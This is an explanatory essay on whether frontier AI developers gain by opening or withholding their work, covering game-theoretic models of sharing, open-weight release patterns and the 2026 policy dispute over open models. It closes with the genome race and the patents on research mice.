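# Transparency and secrecy in the race to develop AI, and how governance can change which one pays

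## What do transparency and secrecy mean in an AI race?

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, companies or states compete to build more capable AI than their rivals, and to build it sooner. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A developer is a company or state project that builds advanced AI, and a frontier developer is one at or near the leading edge. Each developer has to decide what to tell outsiders about its methods, models and progress, and about the dangers it finds. Transparency means letting a specific audience see a specific kind of information, and secrecy means deliberately withholding information from an audience that would use it.

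AI developers' openness about their work has changed a good deal within a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that the new OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. (Weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training; anyone who has them can run and modify the model.) It later kept its leading models closed, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records two explanations. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, said that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Other observers pointed out that the secrecy began around the time the models became commercially valuable. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so outsiders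 can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding its work for safety or for profit.

### Kinds of information and audiences

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about its source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities (what its models can do and what it expects next) or goals, which include its plans and governance. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She also shows that a developer could publish only part of its code, releasing the part that defines what a system is meant to achieve and withholding the part that achieves it. Outsiders could then check the aim without being able to build the system.

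Even the release of weights need not be all or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which classes Meta's Llama 4 as open-weight, describes a possible tiered policy in which developers release the weights of models below some capability threshold and keep the strongest models closed. Who receives information matters as much as what kind of information it is.

| Kind | Public | Rivals alone | Regulator | Third-party evaluator |
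|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and weights | Meta's Llama 4, which anyone can download | – | – | – |
| Science | DeepSeek's papers on its training methods | – | – | – |
| Data | Summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires | – | – | – |
| Safety techniques and known risks | Anthropic's 2025 report on activating stronger protections | Warnings that companies exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Reports of serious incidents under the AI Act | – |
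| Capabilities | Scores on LMArena, a public ranking of models | – | – | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Goals | Alibaba's roadmap toward superintelligence | – | – | – |

Rivals read whatever the public reads, which is why the second column has so little in it. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Alibaba's chief executive announced the company's roadmap along with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, and that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap as a reason for the United States not to pause. A developer that wants someone to act on a danger without giving rivals similar material to cite has to use the narrower channels on the right of the table.

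Releasing a model's weights is also different from being transparent about the model, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, covered five developers that release weights and eight that do not. The open group had the higher average in every domain, but some prominent open-weight developers were quite opaque and some closed ones scored well.

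*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the usual drawbacks of disclosure: it may expose personal information, security weaknesses or trade secrets, and reporting duties may delay work. The report nevertheless says the industry has not reached the Pareto frontier, the point past which more transparency means sacrificing something else of value. If that is right, developers could disclose more while sacrificing little. The report does not treat transparency as a guarantee of accountability.

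### What counts as winning

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The slogan treats several results as one, though some can happen without the others.

The most familiar goal in an AI race is to gain a lead, which means better models and more customers for a company, or an economic and military edge for a state. Keeping the lead is harder because rivals copy, spy and hire away staff. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A long-term strategy may therefore differ from one designed to gain a lead quickly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) puts resilience and risk management at the core of national competition.

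Winning can also mean reaching advanced AI without disaster, such as a war or a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. In this sense, the rivals can all win or all lose. Roussel and colleagues distinguish the two senses of winning in their model of two competing states. A safe win is worth 1 to a state. A safe loss, in which the rival gets there first without a catastrophe, is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may exceed 1. If W is 0.4, a state that safely loses the strategic race still gets 0.6, a fairly good outcome.

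A company that keeps its methods secret may protect its lead without making anyone safer. If it publishes a flaw, it may lose customers but prevent an accident at a competitor. Whether openness is worthwhile depends on whether one is counting the company's commercial position or safety across the industry.

### Nash equilibrium and two games

What a developer should disclose depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be bad for everyone.

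Suppose developers A and B each hold safety findings that the other could use. A developer loses 1 point in staff time and legal exposure by releasing its findings, and gains 3 points by receiving the other's. The numbers are illustrative, and the first in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. Secrecy is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a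 hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

Now add a rule. Findings go into a common pool, and only a developer that contributes may read what the other has put there.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A withholds | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A can no longer benefit from B's work while withholding its own, so A prefers to share if B shares. If B withholds, A still prefers to withhold. Mutual sharing and mutual secrecy are now both Nash equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual sharing. This is a type of coordination game that writers on AI also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. At these payoffs, sharing is the better choice for A if it thinks the chance that B will share is above one in three.

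Governance can also change the payoffs more directly, through fines. Suppose a regulator reliably fined every withholder 2 points in the original game. If B shared, A would get 2 by sharing and 1 by withholding. If B withheld, A would get −1 by sharing and −2 by withholding. Sharing would then be the better choice for A whatever B did.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw a related distinction between commitment devices, which change states' payoffs, and verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives states confidence that others are doing what they say. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they see more hope in verification. They argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because each side needs less confidence the better the good equilibrium is compared with the bad one.

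The choice between racing and slowing down can take either form. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most economic and military tasks. In what follows, F is the payoff for arriving first, S is the payoff for arriving second, x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c is the loss that acceleration by either country imposes on both. A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful raises its chance of arriving first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(F − S).

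If that gain exceeds the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than c, they are in a coordination game. With F at 10, S at 2 and x at 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 4, mutual caution is also stable, and each country gets 6 points if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in that case, because both countries bear the full cost as soon as one accelerates, so a country that stays cautious alone only falls behind.

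*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) derives the same switch from the probability of disaster, p. A side that builds advanced AI alone gains V if it avoids disaster and loses D if it does not, while mutual restraint yields 0. Restraint becomes stable once p exceeds V/(V + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

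Rivals act on what they believe about these quantities, so credible evidence of danger could move them from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. For that to happen, each side must see the evidence and know that the other has seen it, which is impossible if the evidence stays inside one company. Even common knowledge of the dangers is not enough if neither side can tell whether the other is slowing down, which is why Abraham and colleagues ask for verification as well as a shared assessment of risk.

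### Bostrom's case for selective openness

Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world, setting aside whether it profits the developer. By openness he meant, unless he said otherwise, the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He worried most about the last stage before superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ in little except computing power and data, and the race becomes closer.

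When developers are close together, the leader has little time to work on safety without losing its lead. Suppose that developers can install some necessary part of the control mechanism only after the rest of the system works, and that designing and testing it takes six months. A developer a year ahead can do this work and stay in front, but one that is a month ahead would lose first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. Safety measures that reduce performance create the same problem; Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

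He also gives weight to the case for openness. Outside experts can work on an open system, and their help may improve safety more than performance, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, and developers that expect to share in those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. Whatever a developer publishes long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so it may lose little by being open early. But a developer that keeps the option of closing later has not made a credible promise to share.

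Whether openness is desirable depends on what is shared. Openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" to Bostrom, at least if it does not lead to too much openness about other kinds of information. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, since rivals that expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. Sharing code and science risks making the race tighter. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. Knowing how far developers have got helps governments and the public prepare, but in a simple formal model that Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, such knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

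Bostrom calls all this tentative, and it depends on assumptions that he could not check in an essay. One is that developers can share safety findings without revealing much about capabilities. Another is that a leader with extra time would use it to work on safety. Secrecy may preserve the option to pause, but a developer that cares mostly about its commercial lead may never use that option.

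## When does an AI developer gain by opening its work?

Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world, but a developer's managers are more likely to ask whether it benefits the developer. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models the developer's choice as a race in which companies or countries compete for scientific progress, and each one either opens its work or keeps it closed. A competitor wins by getting ahead of its strongest rival. The model leaves out whether anyone does so safely.

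### Help received and help given away

Each developer i has a baseline position dᵢ, the level of progress it would reach without anyone's outside help. If it opens its work it gains δᵢ, because outsiders fix bugs and build extensions, and because a better reputation helps it to hire. Every rival j gains Δᵢⱼ from the same release by studying it and building on it. With a = 1 for a developer that opens and a = 0 for one that stays closed, developer i ends up at

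μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where the sum runs over its rivals. Its utility is its distance from the best of them:

uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ

A developer at 12 whose closest rival is at 9 therefore has a utility of 3, and it would be no better off at 112 if the rival were at 109.

A developer gains by opening its work when the help it receives exceeds the boost to its best competitor. It should open whatever the others do if it would gain more than any rival would, and stay closed whatever they do if every rival would gain more than it would. Otherwise, the choice depends on who its best competitor is.

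Suppose that developers A, B and C stand at 10, 6 and 5, and that each would gain 2 from outsiders' help by opening its work. (The numbers are invented.) Rivals would also gain from the opened work. A's work is worth 3 to each of the others, B's is worth 1 to each, and C's is worth 0.5 to A and 1 to B. If C opens, it moves to 7 and A to 10.5, so C's gap to A narrows from 5 to 3.5. If A opens instead, it moves to 12 and B to 9, so A's lead over B shrinks from 4 to 3. Opening leaves C better off and A worse off, although outsiders give both the same help.

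| Who opens | A's position | B's position | C's position | Gap between A and B | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 10.5 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B and C | 11.5 | 9 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All three | 13.5 | 12 | 11 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Once C has opened, B gains by opening too, since its gap falls from 3.5 to 2.5. A would lose by opening. The two laggards therefore open first while A, the leader, stays closed, and none of the three would gain by changing course alone. Even though A can use whatever the others release, it would have preferred everyone to stay closed, which would have left it with a lead of 4. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total progress, which is 28.5 in this equilibrium and would be 36.5 if all three opened.

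Developers can also open part of their work, and the model allows for this by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose now that complete openness by A would raise B by 1 and C by 4. As A opens up, it gains faster than B, so its lead grows until C draws level with B. At that point A is one-third open and leads by about 4.3. If A opened further, C would be its closest competitor and would gain twice as fast as A, reducing A's lead to 3 at complete openness, so A does best to open a third of its work.

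The example also shows that a leader may open its work when it should keep it closed if it misjudges which rival will be second. Mladenovic and colleagues admit that their results are highly sensitive to the accuracy of every quantity, and they do not estimate those quantities for any actual developer.

They also leave out revenue, misuse and safety. Revenue is easy to add to the example. C would stay closed after all if giving its work away lost it more than 1.5 in sales, and A would open if it could earn more than 1 by selling something that goes with an open model. Misuse is a deeper problem. If criminals use a released model to do damage that sets every developer back by the same amount, the gaps between developers stay the same. Developers that care only about their relative position therefore have no reason to count such harm, so someone else has to take it into account.

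### Who has opened and who has closed

OpenAI's history fits the prediction that leading developers close off their work. In 2019 the company delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but released it later that year. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a long paper but did not release the weights. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety.

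OpenAI had a large lead to protect when it released GPT-4 in spring 2023. GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests). Falcon-40B, an open-weight model released that spring, scored 104. OpenAI released weights again in August 2025, for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which scored 150, without releasing its weights.

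Meta has changed course several times. In July 2024, when Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". A year later he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from the Llama strategy.

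In August Zuckerberg argued for open models again in a 6,500-word essay, published alongside Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that can run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026). He also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta was planning a model more powerful than Muse Spark too, but he did not say whether it would be open (The New York Times, *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*). Meta released the promised weights on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), but it had released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier (AiSeek, *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

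Opening the previous model while keeping the newest closed looks like the partial openness of the second example. Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April is harder to explain as the behaviour of a leader, because Meta was not leading. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was a month older, scored 158. According to an article in Jewish World Review, Meta's motive was to have models that it could charge people to use.

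The Chinese developer Moonshot behaves much as the model predicts for a strong laggard. It released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Park, *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*) and those of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Both were among the best open-weight models in the world and two or three months behind the best closed ones.

A developer that expects to sell access to its models may close them well before it leads. Alibaba was also behind when it turned to closed models. Its Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through the company's servers, scored 149 on Epoch's index in April 2026, below the 152 that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored that month. In November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

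Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. The Paris company Mistral had done the same with Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Both companies were behind the leading closed developers, as we would expect from the model.

Developers also imitate each other. The model does not really capture this, because in it a rival's openness matters only if it changes who the best competitor is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies began releasing weights after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, named DeepSeek as a reason for opening its own. Once customers can download a good model for free, a company with a similar closed model has less revenue left to protect.

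### What a developer can sell around an open model

AI models and computing power are complements, which means that people use them together and tend to buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Nvidia sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models, so it gains when a free model attracts new users, whoever made it. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power in their data centres and stand to gain in the same way. For such companies, the return on opening an AI model includes sales that Mladenovic and colleagues leave out of their model.

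Meta had a related reason to open Llama in 2024. It makes its money from consumer services, and TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes an essay in which Zuckerberg said Meta had to be sure of "not locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". If Llama becomes the standard and outside programmers build their tools around it, Meta benefits even if nobody pays for the model, because those tools suit its own products and no rival can cut it off or raise the price.

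Developers also open their work to help with recruiting. Mladenovic and colleagues list reputation as a benefit of openness because it attracts staff, and developers that can't offer the highest salaries need that benefit more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The chance to publish under their own names may partly compensate researchers for lower pay.

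A developer that is behind may also have no way to compete except on price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much.

A developer has to weigh these gains against the access fees it gives up and perhaps also the loss of user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines sees much less of that feedback. The same essay treats the long-term prospects of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, which seems right given how often Meta has changed its position on openness.

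### How far behind are open-weight models?

Secrecy gives a leading developer time, and several groups have tried to measure how much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The first closed model to score at least 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier, so by this measure the gap was about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, or nearly six months.

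The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the day chosen. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Epoch AI therefore averages the gap over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

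The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on what counts as "not significantly better". Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

Even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch's researchers suspect that the makers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders cannot include them in the comparison.

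Open models are estimated to lag closed ones by slightly more in hacking, the skill that worries security agencies most, than they do on average across general capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch's method to security tests and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

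The faster AI improves, the larger the difference in ability that a gap of a few months between open and closed models represents. Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a gap of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

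### How long secrets last

Rivals can close a gap by learning the leader's secrets or by using enough computing power to make their own discoveries. Secrecy slows only the first, so it matters to the leader which one rivals rely on. Epoch AI examined this question from the perspective of companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which include many Chinese and open-weight developers.

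Ideas leak quickly because researchers gossip, change jobs and work backwards from whatever a company has made public. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, several other companies had their own within months, some of them using a fraction of the computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one runner has shown that something is possible, others put in the effort. A developer can't sell a product and keep secret that it is possible to build.

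Knowledge leaks in both directions, however. Researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral, and others leave poorer laboratories for richer ones. Leaders also read what laggards publish, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, are more useful to developers with more computing power. This casts doubt on the prediction that laggards open first, because Mladenovic and colleagues assume that a laggard's release does little for the leader. In the example above, C opened its work because A gained only 0.5 from it. If A, with ten times the chips, gained more than 2, C would do better to keep its work secret.

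Stealing a model's weights is the most complete kind of leak, because the thief needs only the chips to run them. Someone who copies a method still has to train a model, which takes perhaps three months. It is hard to know how often weights are stolen, since neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it.

A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking into its systems, by asking the model a great many questions and training its own on the answers. Any company that sells access to a closed model is therefore also selling material for copying it. When DeepSeek's researchers distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 percent, and a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI reports that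 MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had alleged to the US Senate that Alibaba carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a company reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy and doubts the saving is as large as tenfold. Distilled models can be better at tests than at other work, and a company that uses distillation still has to build the systems in which a model learns by trial and error. A leading developer could also hinder imitators by keeping its best models for itself or for chosen customers, but it would then give up most of the revenue it hoped to earn by keeping them closed.

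The lead that remains after these leaks rests largely on computing power. A rival that knows exactly what the leader did may still be unable to afford to repeat it. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

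A leading company whose advantage lies in its data centres might therefore publish much of its science and lose little, because published methods help mainly those who have the chips to use them. Releasing its weights would give away most of its lead, since recipients would get the product of its chips without having to do the training themselves.

### The dispute of July 2026

Open models became a political issue in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 had reached the level of the frontier and officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, promoted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July, and Zuckerberg published his own article the next day.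 Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the dispute as a disagreement about what the danger is. Huang and Zuckerberg feared that a few companies would control AI, while Amodei feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, factories and small firms use AI without depending on a single supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They also say that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to find and fix weaknesses first. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Zuckerberg put the matter in terms of power. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him as saying that the question of the age is "who will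 have access to it".

Amodei conceded much of this. In his post for Anthropic, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never releases. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

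His main objection to open weights was that nobody can take them back. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or repair a safeguard quickly. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the copies stay in circulation. The letter's signatories accept this but draw a different conclusion from it. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

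Part of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably varies with the kind of attack. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders could make such attacks less effective by delivering fixes faster. They would have more trouble responding in time to a biological attack. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from materials that are easy to get, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

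Open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders who use the closed models have a head start before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. This is why AISI treats the gap as advance notice. It may be long enough to repair a good deal of software, but not to prepare for a new disease. The head start also exists only while somebody keeps the strongest models closed. The letter's claim that defenders need open models is therefore weaker than it looks for those who can buy access to closed ones, and stronger for those who can't or who must not send their data to an outside company.

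Some advocates of openness have reconsidered. Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who favours open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether the wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October had proved him wrong. He thought the risks had begun to materialise, though he took the strain on security teams as a sign that people were patching.

Each side had something to gain from its position. In the worked example, A would be better off if B and C could not open their work, and Anthropic's critics accused it of wanting a ban for that reason. Amodei replied that protection from competition had never been his goal. On the other side, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models. But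 OpenAI and Google do sell closed models, and both had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* by August, while Anthropic had not. Self-interest explains some of the signatures, but it does not show whether the arguments are sound.

The two camps also disagreed less about distillation than their tone suggested. The signatories defend it as an ordinary technique and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, a proposal Amodei quoted with approval. In practice, it is hard to tell an ordinary customer from a rival collecting training data, because both pay for answers.

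Both sides also want testing, but at different times. The letter's signatories would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei would test a model before its release. This difference may be small for a closed model, which its owner can withdraw when harm appears, but it is large for an open one, because the weights are on other people's computers by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm. A useful test of an open model would also have to examine what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated and decided against a ban on open models by September.

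## What happened when research in other fields was opened or closed?

Both camps in the dispute over open-weight models relied on forecasts, because nobody can run the AI race both openly and secretly and compare the results. Economists have found situations close to such a test in other fields, where a contract, a patent or a wartime order restricted some discoveries and left similar ones free. Researchers could then count what followed from each. Most of these studies measure how fast a field advances, not safety or the commercial success of those who share.

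### The race for the human genome

An open and a closed competitor raced to sequence the human genome, which means working out the order of the chemical units that make up its DNA. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, that intended to sequence the whole genome within three years.

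The public laboratories shared their data under a rule now known as the Bermuda Principles. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. A laboratory that broke the rule could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant, a penalty that worked rather like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma.

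Celera released its data on very different terms. From 2001 anyone could view the data for free, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010). Everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and give the results away, but Venter said his customers "didn't want to wait for it."

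Celera's arrival seems to have sped up the public project, which brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised an early draft. Many observers attributed the change to Celera. The two sides published their drafts together in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project carried on and finished in April 2003. The race for first place was more or less a draw. Celera had sold its customers a head start of about two years, because the public project was steadily giving away the same product.

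Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total, until the public project sequenced them again. Williams compared these with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers about each Celera gene and 2.1 about each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

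This comparison overstates the effect because some public laboratories had started with genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33.

Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict when it was re-sequenced. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but their knowledge of the genes freed in 2003 stayed about a year behind, so they did not make up the time lost to the extra year of restriction. Taking all her tests together, she estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

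The restrictions did this much harm even though academics could use the data for free and companies could buy a licence. A company with an idea for a new test had to reveal it to Celera to negotiate a licence, and Celera could then develop the test itself. Academics were unsure what the contract permitted. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

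Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. If so, the estimate overstates the loss to the field as a whole. Williams also takes Celera's entry as given. If Celera joined the race because it hoped to sell data, and its entry made the public project finish two years early, it may have done more good than harm despite restricting its data. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the benefit and avoided the harm by paying Celera a fixed sum to put its genes in the public domain.

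### Cheaper mice

Everyone knew in advance when Celera's restrictions would end, but researchers who used genetically engineered mice had no warning of when theirs would. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering these mice. Cre-lox switches off a gene in a particular tissue, and Onco makes mice prone to cancer. Academics who wanted a licence had to report to DuPont on their progress every year, limit their informal exchanges of mice and promise the company a share of the revenue from any commercial product.

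In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop these conditions for academic research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a laboratory that wanted a mouse then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee. Nothing changed for "knock-out" mice, which lack a chosen gene, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

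Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to measure the effect of openness. For each of 2,171 types of mouse, they counted how often later papers cited the article that first described it. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the others were the comparison group. Citations to the articles on the newly opened mice rose by 30 percent relative to the rest. The effect grew over time, from 22 percent in the first three years after a short adjustment period to 43 percent later.

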